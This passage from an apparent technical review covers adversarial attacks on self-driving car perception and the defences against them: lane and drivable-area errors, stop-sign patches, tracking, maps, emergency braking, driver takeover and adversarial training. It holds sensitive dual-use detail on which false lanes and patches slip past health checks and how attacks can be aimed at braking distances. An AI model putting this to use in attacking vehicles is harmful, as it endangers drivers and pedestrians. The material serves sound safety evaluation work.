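Sahu and colleagues' detector, also called AD², checks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between two successive frames. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of the three attacks. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card, compared with 0.26 for an older detector that was 98.1% accurate.

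AD²'s perfect score is limited evidence of its reliability, because it had trained on the same three attacks in the same simulator, although on a different route, and no attacker tried to evade it. It raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.17%, or about two false alarms a minute at 20 frames per second.

Domeke and colleagues instead check the separate exposures before the camera merges them. Their software compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference and discards any that doesn't match. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error fell from 60.5% to 12.6%.

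This test also favoured the defence, because the researchers always corrupted only the longest exposure. A real car would meet sudden changes in light, such as at a tunnel exit, that could look like an attack. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per image, more than two frame intervals at 20 frames per second, although its code was not optimised for speed.

A false lane on the road can pass all these checks. The Tesla stickers and the strips of sunlight were physically on the road, so every camera and every exposure would show them in matching positions, and they would move naturally from frame to frame as the car approached. The image is accurate, but the network misinterprets the marks. To detect the error, the car needs other evidence about where the lane is.

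In a Level 3 car, a failed health check can trigger a request for the driver to take over, but a false lane triggers no such warning. The car still needs a safe way to continue or stop after the warning, and an attacker could make health checks fail to force cars to stop.

Some camera attacks could also pass a health check. Tape that shifts the image by one degree without blurring it would affect every frame equally, so comparing successive frames would not reveal the shift. Comparing the image with one from an uncovered camera with an overlapping view might expose it, as might checking whether the horizon and lane lines still fit the camera's calibration.

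## When does a lower segmentation score change how the car drives?

Suppose a lane line is 2 pixels wide and the network draws it 1 pixel too far to the right. The true and predicted lines share 1 pixel out of a combined 3, so the IoU is 0.33. With the earlier example camera (focal length 1,000 pixels), one pixel at 26 m corresponds to 2.6 cm of road, so the car would hardly react.

Suppose the true drivable area covers 120,000 pixels, and the network marks all of it plus 2,400 pixels beyond the kerb. The IoU is 120,000 / 122,400, or 0.98. The extra pixels could form a strip 40 pixels wide and 60 rows tall along the kerb. On flat ground, the strip would run from about 10 m to 20 m ahead of the car and be 0.4 to 0.8 m wide. If the car's planned path used the strip, the car could put a wheel on the pavement and kill a pedestrian.

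IoU measures how much of the segmentation is wrong, but the car's response depends more on where the wrong pixels are, which way they shift the path and how long the error lasts. For example, if a planner follows the midpoint between two lane lines and the network places both lines 30 cm too far to the right, the path moves 30 cm to the right. If the network instead places the left line 30 cm too far right and the right line 30 cm too far left, the IoU is about the same but the path does not move.

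### How quickly an error becomes a lane departure

A car travelling at speed v and heading at an angle θ to the lane moves sideways at v · sin θ. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a heading error of 1 degree gives a sideways speed of 0.52 m/s. A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in about 1.7 seconds. If the error lasts one frame at 20 frames per second, the car moves 2.6 cm sideways.

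The 1.7-second figure holds only if nothing corrects the drift. If the network rotates the detected lane by 1 degree but still places its near end correctly, the car's measured distance from the lane centre grows as it drifts, and the controller steers it back. With a controller that aims for a point 30 m ahead on the detected path, the car would settle about 0.52 m off-centre, still inside the lane. An attack that also shifts the near end, so that the car always appears centred, removes this correction.

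### Scoring a lane detector by where the car goes

Lane detection papers usually report accuracy and F1, which depend on the 20-pixel and 85% limits described earlier. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, point out that nobody has justified these limits. With the example camera, 20 pixels is 20 cm at a distance of 10 m and 1 m at 50 m, but errors close to the car affect steering more. The scores also give the far line of a neighbouring lane as much weight as the lines of the car's own lane.

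Their alternative, end-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD), is the car's largest distance from the lane centre during a short drive:

E2E-LD = max |Lₜ − Cₜ| for all frames t up to T.

Lₜ is the car's sideways position, Cₜ is the position of the lane centre, and T is 20 frames, or one second. The measurement requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's steering and braking change its next camera image. openpilot 0.6.6's steering software responds to the detected lines, and a motion model and warped recordings produce the next image, as in the earlier road-patch experiments.

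This is too slow to run during training, so Sato and Chen also define per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD). It uses the detector for one frame and then lets the simulated car follow the true lane centre:

PSLD = (1/P) · max |L̃ₜ − Cₜ| for t from 1 to P.

L̃ₜ is the simulated position and P is the number of simulated frames, which is 10 in the main results. PSLD estimates how far one frame's error would push the car.

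The researchers labelled 100 one-second clips of real driving at more than 30 mph (48 km/h) and added a simulated road patch, 3.6 m wide and 36 m long, to each. They tested the same four research detectors from their earlier comparison. Lower deviation and higher F1 are better.

| Detector | Deviation, no attack | F1, no attack | Deviation, attack | F1, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.21 m | 84% | 0.48 m | 31% |
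| UltraFast | 0.18 m | 81% | 0.58 m | 21% |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.20 m | 50% | 0.38 m | 13% |
| LaneATT | 0.21 m | 75% | 0.72 m | 14% |

Without an attack, PolyLaneNet's F1 is 34 points below SCNN's, but the car stays equally close to the lane centre with either detector. Under attack, PolyLaneNet has the lowest F1, yet the car deviates least from the lane centre with it. Choosing a detector by its F1 under attack would favour SCNN, even though the car strays further with SCNN than with PolyLaneNet.

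Sato and Chen also correlated the scores with E2E-LD across clips. Under attack, the correlations for accuracy and F1 ranged from −0.28 to 0.08, so even the strongest explains only about 8% of the variation in deviation. The correlations for PSLD were 0.93 to 0.97. Changing the 20-pixel and 85% limits did not fix the weak correlations for accuracy and F1. Measuring errors in metres on an overhead view raised the average correlation only to 0.29, partly because distant points have large errors but little effect on steering.

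On unattacked clips, accuracy and F1 had correlations of −0.55 to −0.65 with E2E-LD. Since a larger deviation is worse, higher scores went with better driving. Sato and Chen take the correlations to mean that better scores may have made driving worse, but they appear to have read the sign backwards. The usual scores were therefore moderately informative on clean images and almost uninformative under attack.

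PSLD's near-perfect correlation under attack should also be interpreted with some caution. PSLD was calculated on frames from a simulated drive in which the attack had already pushed the car off-centre, so it probably includes part of the deviation it is supposed to predict. On unattacked clips, its correlation with E2E-LD ranged from 0.38 to 0.93.

The ranking of the detectors also depends on their training data. After further training on 100 more clips from the same source, PolyLaneNet's accuracy on unattacked images rose from 78% to 93%, and its deviation fell from 0.20 m to 0.13 m. But its deviation under attack, which tests on unattacked images would not reveal, rose from 0.38 m to 0.54 m, slightly more than SCNN's 0.52 m.

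E2E-LD covers only one second of driving and does not include other traffic. A car drifting at 0.52 m/s would be only about half a metre off-centre when the test ended and would cross the line later. A similar score for drivable area would be calculated by running the planner on the predicted mask and measuring how far the path goes past the real kerb, much as the map-construction studies did with road boundaries.

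### Tracking and braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that several published attacks fooled a network in most frames but did not make a car drive dangerously. They studied patches that hide stop signs from object detectors. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 m to 4 m away, and measured how often four detectors found each sign at each distance. In a driving simulator, they then deleted sign detections at random to match the measured rates. The simulated car drove using an object tracker, the lane-following planner from the open-source driving system Apollo, and openpilot's speed control.

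The most successful attack hid the stop sign 71.2% of the time, but the car did not run the sign in any attacked trial at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The 71.2% miss rate overstates the attack's effect because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five furthest the detector could not find an unaltered sign either. The same calculation for the unaltered sign gives a miss rate of 66%. In two of the closer ranges, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

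Tracking explains much of the remaining gap. A tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it for several frames in a row. If the detector misses the sign in each frame independently with probability q, the chance of missing it in R particular consecutive frames is q^R. For R = 6, the setting used in Apollo, this is 5% when q = 0.6 and 53% when q = 0.9. The attack therefore has to hide the sign in almost every frame, and do so before the car reaches its braking distance, which is about 15 m at 30 mph. One attack with an average success rate of 53% still let the detector find the sign in 90% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 m away.

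Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which missing the sign would affect braking. The attacks' average success rate at hiding the sign rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, while the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line rose from zero to about 70%. The modest model-level improvement had a large effect on driving because it came at those distances.

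The original result also depends on how hard the car can brake. From 35 mph, a car needs about 20 m to stop at 6 m/s² and 36 m at 3.4 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker setting and 50% with the setting from Autoware, another open-source driving system. At 6 m/s², it caused none. Deleting detections at random may also make attacks look weaker than they are, because real misses probably come in clusters, as successive frames show a sign from nearly the same angle.

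Tracking can compensate for missed detections when a patch hides a stop sign, but it probably gives less protection against a false lane line that appears in every frame. In the sunlight experiments described earlier, tracking removed at most 68% of the false lines.

### Errors in the path and errors beside it

An error also has to affect the space the planner would use. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Zhang, Lou and colleagues attacked two networks that use a pair of cameras to locate vehicles and other objects. They passed the detected objects from 600 real scenes to a planner with a goal 15 m ahead in the same lane or a neighbouring one. They defined the safe driving rate as the share of scenes in which the planner found a collision-free path.

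A digital attack on the network DSGN reduced its detection precision from 71% to 22%, but the safe driving rate for staying in lane hardly changed, from 95.8% to 96.0%. On the other network, Stereo R-CNN, a patch in a random position lowered precision only from 56% to 53%, but the safe driving rate fell from 95.3% to 80.1%. Placing the patch in the part of the image showing the lane ahead lowered the rate to 54.7%.

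Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to where nonexistent "ghost" objects appeared. The digital attack mostly created them beside the road, where they lowered precision without blocking the car. The patch could create one in the car's intended path. The safe driving rate was 74.4% when the patch was on the side the car was meant to go towards and 90.1% when it was elsewhere, close to the 88.1% without an attack.

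The strict precision score may also explain part of the gap. A detected vehicle counts as correct only if the predicted and true 3D boxes have an IoU above 70%. If the network places the box of a 4 m car 0.8 m too far forward, the IoU is 67% and the detection counts as wrong, even though a planner would still avoid roughly the right space.

Most unsafe results came from scenes where the planner found no path. With the patch in the lane ahead, it found a path in 57.5% of scenes, and 4.7% of those paths led to a collision. A car without a path might stop safely, so the 54.7% safe rate does not mean that nearly half of the cars would crash. The study also planned each path from a single moment and never moved the car, so it could not show whether later images would correct the error.

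### Rules between the network and the wheels

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports closed-loop tests of three complete driving agents, Rails, NEAT and TCP, in the CARLA simulator. These research systems from 2021 and 2022 competed on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of simulated driving systems. The attacker knew each agent's vision network but not the software around it, and placed a patch on the road.

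Patches designed to stop the car stopped all three agents before they completed their routes. A random pattern did not stop TCP, and neither did a patch optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting.

Patches designed to change the steering caused errors in the networks of the driving agents TCP and NEAT but did not make the cars leave their lanes. Both agents predict a series of points for the car to follow. If these points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, a rule replaces the predicted direction with the direction of the target. On a straight road, the patch made TCP's network predict a left turn, but the car kept going straight. When the researchers switched off the rule, TCP left its lane. They calculate that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

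NEAT still turned correctly with the rule switched off. Wong and colleagues suggest that its controller, which converts the predicted points into steering commands, suppressed the attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they replaced NEAT's prediction with a constant wrong direction and disabled the rule, the controller followed it and the car left its lane. The patch probably changed the prediction too little or too briefly to alter the car's path.

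The GPS rule corrects only the direction of travel, so it can't prevent a false stop. It may also work less well on a real car than in simulation, because ordinary satellite navigation can be off by more than the 0.9 m between a car and its lane line. The experiment is good evidence that the software around the segmentation model can block a steering attack. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen on real roads, because it covered two locations and used patches that emitted their own light to avoid the simulator's lighting effects.

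### Planners that choose from a list

Some newer planners have no such rule. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked four research planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths, 4,096 in one case, and choose the highest-scoring one. If a safe path scores 0.52 and a dangerous one 0.50, shifting the difference by just over 0.02 makes the planner switch to the dangerous path. These planners don't average over several frames, which would soften such an error, and no later check examines the chosen path.

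The researchers altered the front camera image by up to 8 grey levels per colour channel. They compared a general attack, which distorts the image encoder's features in any direction, with one designed to shift the planned path forwards or sideways or to cause sudden braking. The table shows the share of scenes in which the car was at fault for a collision.

| Planner | No attack | Attack on encoder features | Attack on planned path |
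|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 25.8% |

Attacks with the same limit on pixel changes had very different effects on driving because they had different objectives. The terms within an objective also affected different failures. In a smaller test on DiffusionDrive, removing the term that pushed the path forwards reduced collisions from 63% to 41%, while removing the term that pushed it sideways reduced the off-road rate from 41% to 4%. A test that only distorted encoder features would have made DiffusionDrive look almost perfectly robust.

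Simulated patches on other vehicles were much weaker. Over the larger set of driving recordings, they raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%. Off-road rates changed by at most about one percentage point.

Bouzidi and colleagues also report an "attack success rate", which is a poor measure of danger. On one driving recording, a random patch had a success rate of 100% against GTRS-Aug, but the collision rate stayed at 16.7%. Their conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate under the digital attack, but in the results that figure is the off-road rate for GTRS-DP.

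All these figures come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores each planned path against recorded traffic. In the benchmark, other road users don't react, and the camera images never show the result of following the bad path. A real car would plan again a fraction of a second later, when it might recover or the attack might succeed again. The results show that an attack can affect the planned path, but they don't show that 25.8% to 50.7% of cars would crash.

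### Tests on small vehicles

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked a small physical robot vehicle as it followed a track at 1 to 2 m/s. One network predicted a point on the road ahead, and a simple controller steered towards it. No tracker smoothed the predictions. They ran each attack ten times, each time with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack.

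The researchers measured how far the steering value differed from its average in unattacked runs.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changed steering commands | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| PGD on camera images | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Dropped frames | below 0.1 | 74.8% |

PGD, the multi-step pixel attack, ran on the vehicle's own computer and slowed it down. Delay alone probably doesn't explain the steering error, since dropping frames reduced the frame rate even more but hardly changed the steering. The perturbation is a bigger problem for interpreting the result, because most of it was random noise. The attack could change a pixel by about 57 grey levels, roughly seven times the limit in most of the digital experiments described earlier. It started from random noise within this 57-level limit and then took ten steps of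 about half a grey level each. Ordinary noise might therefore have disturbed the steering almost as much.

The projected lines are clearer evidence because they reached the network through a real camera and barely affected the frame rate. They changed the steering of a moving vehicle, but the deviation figure does not show whether the vehicle left the track. Part of the deviation may also come from bends, where even normal steering differs from the average.

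Dropped frames had little effect on the robot, but they would probably matter more on a motorway. At a quarter of the usual 30 frames per second, the robot travels 13 to 27 cm between images, while a car at 30 m/s travels 4 m. The car would therefore travel much farther on a wrong steering command before the next image could correct it.

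## Which parts of the vehicle can catch a perception error in time?

After the network outputs a false lane line or a wrong road edge, other parts of the car may still prevent an accident, but only if they have information that the attack has not corrupted and act before the car crosses the real lane line or road edge.

### Checks on the lane's shape and movement

The simplest checks use the network's own output. Tracking can reject a line that jumps sideways or appears for only a frame or two, but in the sunlight experiments it removed at most 68% of the false lines.

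A width check compares the gap between the left and right lines with normal lane widths. It can catch a false line that shrinks a 3.6 m lane to 2 m. It misses an attack that moves both lines 30 cm to the right, because the detected lane is still 3.6 m wide. The check also needs both lines. *LSM* (2024), which proposes a safety score for lane detectors, gives a score of zero when a detector finds only one marking, because the lane's width is then uncertain.

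A curvature check rejects bends that are too sharp for the road, but a gentle false bend can be enough to cause an accident. A car that follows a curve of radius R at speed v moves sideways from its original course by about

y = v²t² / 2R

after t seconds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a false bend with a radius of 1,450 m moves the car 0.9 m in 1.7 seconds, which takes it from the centre of the lane to the line. Real motorways have bends like this, so the check has no reason to reject it.

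Similar checks on the drivable area can catch a sudden halving of its width, but they would probably miss a 40 cm strip of pavement wrongly added along the kerb.

### Maps, lidar and radar

Radar detects vehicles and guard rails well, but thin paint reflects almost no signal, so radar can rarely confirm or contradict a lane line. It could still detect a guard rail across an area that the camera-based system has classified as drivable.

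Lidar can measure the height of a kerb, and Sato and colleagues note that it can also detect lane markings, because paint reflects laser light differently from asphalt. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should not register a strip of sunlight as paint, as a camera might, but both sensors might register a white sticker as paint. Neither radar nor lidar can distinguish the car's own lane from the oncoming one by its surface.

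*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving: A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) used real lidar data to check the reported positions of objects and caught about 90% of the larger errors. The monitor missed some because other objects blocked the lidar's view, and it did not check lane lines. Lidar can also be attacked, and *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) notes that most research on runtime safety mechanisms assumes that nobody is manipulating the sensors.

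Comparing the detected lane or road edge with a stored map can reveal a false one, if the map is current and the car knows its position. Suppose the car's estimate of its sideways position can be wrong by 0.5 m and the lane detector by 0.2 m. To avoid false alarms, the software has to tolerate a disagreement of 0.7 m between the map and the detector. An attack could then typically move the car 0.7 m, most of the way to the line, before the alarm sounds.

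Roadworks can make a map outdated, so the camera may be right when the two disagree. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem. A map that the car builds while driving is more current, but it comes from the same cameras, so it can't serve as an independent check. Lou and colleagues add that some systems combine such maps from many cars, which could spread an error to other vehicles.

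Camera-based lane detection can also be used to check a car's estimated position on its map, which false GPS signals can shift sideways. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents LD³, a system that does this for Level 4 cars. On recorded sensor data, LD³ detected every attack before the car touched the lane boundary and raised no false alarms. It needs visible lane markings, but only 15 of 1,813 possible attack attempts succeeded on road sections without them. Shen and colleagues did not consider simultaneous attacks on the lane detector and the position estimate, which could make them agree on the same wrong position.

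### Steering limits

A steering limiter restricts how quickly or how hard the car can turn, without checking where the lane is. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can be enough at Level 2 because the limiter prevents extreme swerves that a driver could not correct, and the driver handles the milder ones.

A car can still leave its lane quickly within such limits. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, give 3 m/s² as the maximum sideways acceleration that the systems they studied may apply. A car that is driving straight and begins to accelerate sideways at that rate covers the 0.9 m to the line in 0.77 seconds.

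A stricter limit would give the driver more time, but it would also stop the car from following some real bends. In road tests with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot, the 3 m/s² limit already caused cars to drift into the oncoming lane in tight curves.

### Warnings and emergency braking

A lane-departure warning sounds when the car gets too close to a detected line. It can catch a steering error if the detected line is correct, but it may not sound if the line is false. In the real-car test by Sato and colleagues, a 2019 Toyota Camry running openpilot hit cardboard boxes in all ten trials, and the warning never sounded because it used the same lane detector as the steering.

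Toyota's collision warning and automatic emergency braking on the Camry did not depend on openpilot's lane detector, but they did not prevent the crashes. The warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the brakes never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota set the system to brake only when a collision is extremely likely, to avoid braking by mistake. The test obstacles were also made of cardboard, which reflects radar poorly, so a real barrier or truck might have triggered the brakes.

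Emergency braking reacts to obstacles, so it does nothing about a false lane until something is in the car's way. If a drivable-area error sends the car onto a pavement, emergency braking may detect a pedestrian there but will probably not react to the kerb. It also can't correct a network that marks clear road as blocked.

Some emergency braking systems use camera estimates that an attack can corrupt. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) digitally altered the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded driving videos. When the vehicle was less than 20 m away, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 m in openpilot's distance estimate, while random noise caused an error of 0.3 m.

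### Testing the layers together

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested how several layers work together. They connected openpilot 0.9.7 to the driving simulator MetaDrive. The car travelled at 50 mph (80 km/h) towards a slower vehicle, which kept a steady speed, accelerated, slowed down or stopped suddenly. In two other scenarios, another vehicle cut in or the nearer of two vehicles changed lanes. They planned 120 runs per attack, ten for each combination of the six scenarios and two starting distances.

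The researchers altered the network's output by amounts taken from earlier patch studies, rather than placing patches in the simulation. One attack changed the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead by 10 to 38 m. Another changed the predicted curvature of the path by 3% when the car crossed a marked area, which could change the steering angle by up to 10 degrees. The third combined both.

They then added these safety layers:

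- **Emergency braking** used either the attacked distance or an independent, correct one.
- **A command check** blocked acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking above 3.5 m/s².
- **A simulated driver** reacted 2.5 seconds after a trigger. The driver braked after a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, speeding, a short following distance or a vehicle cutting in. After a lane-departure warning, or when the car was less than 0.5 m from a line, the driver steered back to the centre.
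- **A backup neural network** took over when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. It received unattacked sensor data.

Without these layers, every attacked run ended in an accident, meaning that the car hit the vehicle ahead, left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

| Active layers | False distance | False curvature | Both |
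|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command check | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency braking, attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking, independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, check and braking, attacked data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, check and braking, independent data | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Backup neural network | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

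Each figure comes from about 120 runs, so differences of less than about 13 percentage points could be due to chance. When the attack falsified the distance, giving emergency braking independent data made a much larger difference, raising the share of prevented accidents from 19.2% to 100%.

Independent data made almost no difference when the attack falsified the curvature. Emergency braking still prevented about 40% of those accidents because the car accelerated towards the vehicle ahead and triggered the brakes before leaving its lane. Every scenario had a vehicle ahead. On an empty road, emergency braking would probably prevent none of these lane departures.

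When the attack falsified the distance, the backup network cut collisions with the vehicle ahead from 82.5% to 1.7% of runs but increased lane departures or side collisions from 17.5% to 65.8% of runs.

#### When safety layers get in each other's way

The driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents in the combined attack. Adding the command check and emergency braking reduced the share prevented to 50.0% or 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver but was less effective against lane departures.

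The table doesn't fully support this explanation. Adding only the command check reduced the figure to 38.3%, and adding emergency braking then raised it again. The check may have limited the driver's own braking, but the study didn't test this. Either way, a manufacturer can't assume that adding a safety layer makes the car safer, so it needs to test the layers together.

#### How far the results apply

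Even without an attack, openpilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs, ten of them in the scenario where the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. Some of the accidents in the attacked runs may therefore have been unrelated to the attack.

The curvature attack also appears to have left the detected lane lines intact, so the lane-departure warning could still work, whereas the attack on the Camry disabled it. The simulated emergency braking system appears to have braked much more readily than the Camry's. At 50 mph, the simulated system began braking at 90% of full force when a collision was about 5.9 seconds away. The figures for false curvature may therefore be too optimistic for a real patch on the road.

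Together, the driver, command check and camera-fed emergency braking prevented about 46% of curvature accidents both at normal road friction and at half that level, but 18.3% at a quarter of normal friction, roughly that of an icy road.

### How long does a driver need?

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* calls a failure silent when the automation fails without alerting the driver. A false lane usually causes a silent failure. The driver has to notice that the car is going the wrong way, put both hands on the wheel and steer back.

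In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the driver alone prevented 77.5% of accidents caused by false curvature with a reaction time of 1 second, 48.3% with 2.5 seconds and 40.0% with 3.5 seconds.

Real drivers may react faster than 2.5 seconds and still be too late. Paula and colleagues tested 32 people in a driving simulator in which lane centring let the car drift into the oncoming lane on a bend. The participants took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, and none kept the car in its lane. The researchers matched the simulated drift and warnings to their road tests of the Volkswagen and Tesla systems, in which the takeover warning appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line.

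The road-patch attack on openpilot moved the car out of its lane in an average of at most 0.903 seconds, less than the fastest of these reactions. A slower drift gives the driver more time, but the driver can't react until the drift is noticeable. Suppose a car traveling at 30 m/s with a heading error of 1 degree has drifted 0.3 m when the driver notices, and is still 0.6 m from the lane line. It reaches the line 1.15 seconds later, just before the fastest driver in the simulator would have begun to steer.

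Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers on a closed track with sharp bends and stationary obstacles. Neither car ever asked the driver to take over, although some tests triggered warnings. Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over braking. They tested only two drivers, both experienced and fully briefed, so ordinary drivers may well need longer.

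Drivers also struggle to override the car when it brakes for no reason, as it might if the network marked clear road as blocked. In a second test by Paula and colleagues, emergency braking activated by mistake, and 25 of the 32 participants failed to override it with the accelerator. Sixteen of the participants had received the kind of information about the system that a car manual provides.

### When no driver is watching the road

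A Level 3 car can't rely on the driver to correct a sudden swerve. Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their simplified example, separate camera, radar and lidar channels each check for obstacles, and the car brakes if at least two request it. An error in one sensor therefore can't by itself prevent braking for a real obstacle or cause braking for a nonexistent one.

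If the sensors fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that at least two miss an obstacle is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

If three sensors fail independently in about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of encounters, at least two fail together in about 1 in 90,000. If something also blinds two sensors at once in just 1 of every 10,000 encounters, that chance rises about tenfold. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An attacker can create one deliberately, so failure rates from normal driving don't show how likely it is.

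The example also contains a possible common cause of failure. Each channel brakes only for an obstacle in the car's own lane, and all three appear to share one lane estimate, which comes from the camera and a map with GPS. If this estimate is wrong, all three channels could fail to brake for an obstacle that their sensors correctly detected. Werling and colleagues omit lane-estimate errors from the example for simplicity and say that BMW's actual system is more complicated.

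Some designs separate the channels further. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, each building a complete model of the surroundings. This description comes from the company itself and doesn't show how well the second channel finds lane lines. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a backup that detects objects with geometric rules instead of a neural network. The backup could avoid errors that only a neural network would make, but detecting objects does not reveal a false lane.

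#### Stopping safely

Once the car has detected a problem, it still needs a safe path. In the simulations in *The Safety Shell* (2023), when the main planner produced a dangerous path, some designs could only stop, because they had no second planner to find a way around the obstacle.

To stop within its lane, a car needs a correct estimate of where the lane is. If it brakes at 3 m/s² from 108 km/h, it travels 150 m before stopping, and an uncorrected heading error of 1 degree moves it 2.6 m sideways, well into the next lane. From 60 km/h, it travels 46 m and moves 0.8 m sideways, just within the 0.9 m margin. A low speed limit therefore makes a controlled stop much safer when the lane estimate is uncertain.

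LD³ also has to steer during the stop, when either the lane detector or the position estimate could be wrong. It combines the two and gives less weight to the one that would move the car further sideways. In tests on recorded driving data, the car always stopped without crossing the lane boundary, and the system also worked on a full-size test vehicle. When Shen and colleagues attacked the lane detector instead of the GPS signal, the car still stopped safely.

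## Which defences make the perception network harder to fool?

Tracking, maps and emergency braking can only limit the damage after the network has made an error. Developers can also try to prevent the error by training the network differently, cleaning its input or checking its output before the planner uses it.

The evidence for these defences depends on how hard the attacker in each test tried to beat them. Suppose a defence rejects any image with a suspicion score s above a limit c. An attack prepared for the unprotected network raises the loss and ignores s. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, instead solves

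maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to s(x + δ) ≤ c.

A defence that has faced only the ordinary attack may fail as soon as someone aims at it.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training teaches the network to label attacked images correctly. Song and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of (1/N) Σ [ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ].

θ is the network's weights, N is the number of training images, and λ sets how much the attacked images count. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a perturbation within the limit ε can cause.

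Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. For each batch of images, the training software runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With k attack steps, training takes about k + 1 times as much computation, according to *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023).

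If the training attack is too weak, the network learns almost nothing useful. Croce and colleagues trained one network in several ways on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, always with an attack limit of 4 grey levels. They then attacked each version with SEA, their set of three attacks. The "robust" encoders had already been adversarially trained as image classifiers. An epoch is one pass through the training images. The last four columns give mIoU in per cent at the attack limits shown, in grey levels.

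| Encoder at the start | PGD steps in training | Epochs | Clean | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 2.4 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |

Two-step training from an ordinary encoder gave no protection after 50 epochs. Starting from a robust encoder gave better protection than 300 epochs from an ordinary one, and took a sixth of the training time. Even the best network in the table was nearly useless against pixel changes of 12 grey levels, three times the limit used in its training. A patch can change pixels by far more than that, so there is no reason to expect that training against small pixel changes will protect against patches.

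#### The price in clean accuracy

On PASCAL VOC, the robust networks' clean mIoU was only about two points below the 77.2% achieved with ordinary training. Results on street images look less favourable. Song and colleagues report the following figures, in per cent, for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes.

| Training | Clean mIoU | mIoU under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.09 | 1.54 |
| 3-step PGD | 52.64 | 19.19 |
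| 7-step PGD | 46.69 | 21.92 |
| 7-step EroSeg | 50.94 | 25.41 |

The best of these networks lost nine points on clean images and kept about 25% under a fairly weak attack. A car processes clean images all the time and attacked ones rarely, if ever, so losing those nine points could easily reduce safety more than the defence improves it. None of these experiments measured this loss for lane lines or drivable area.

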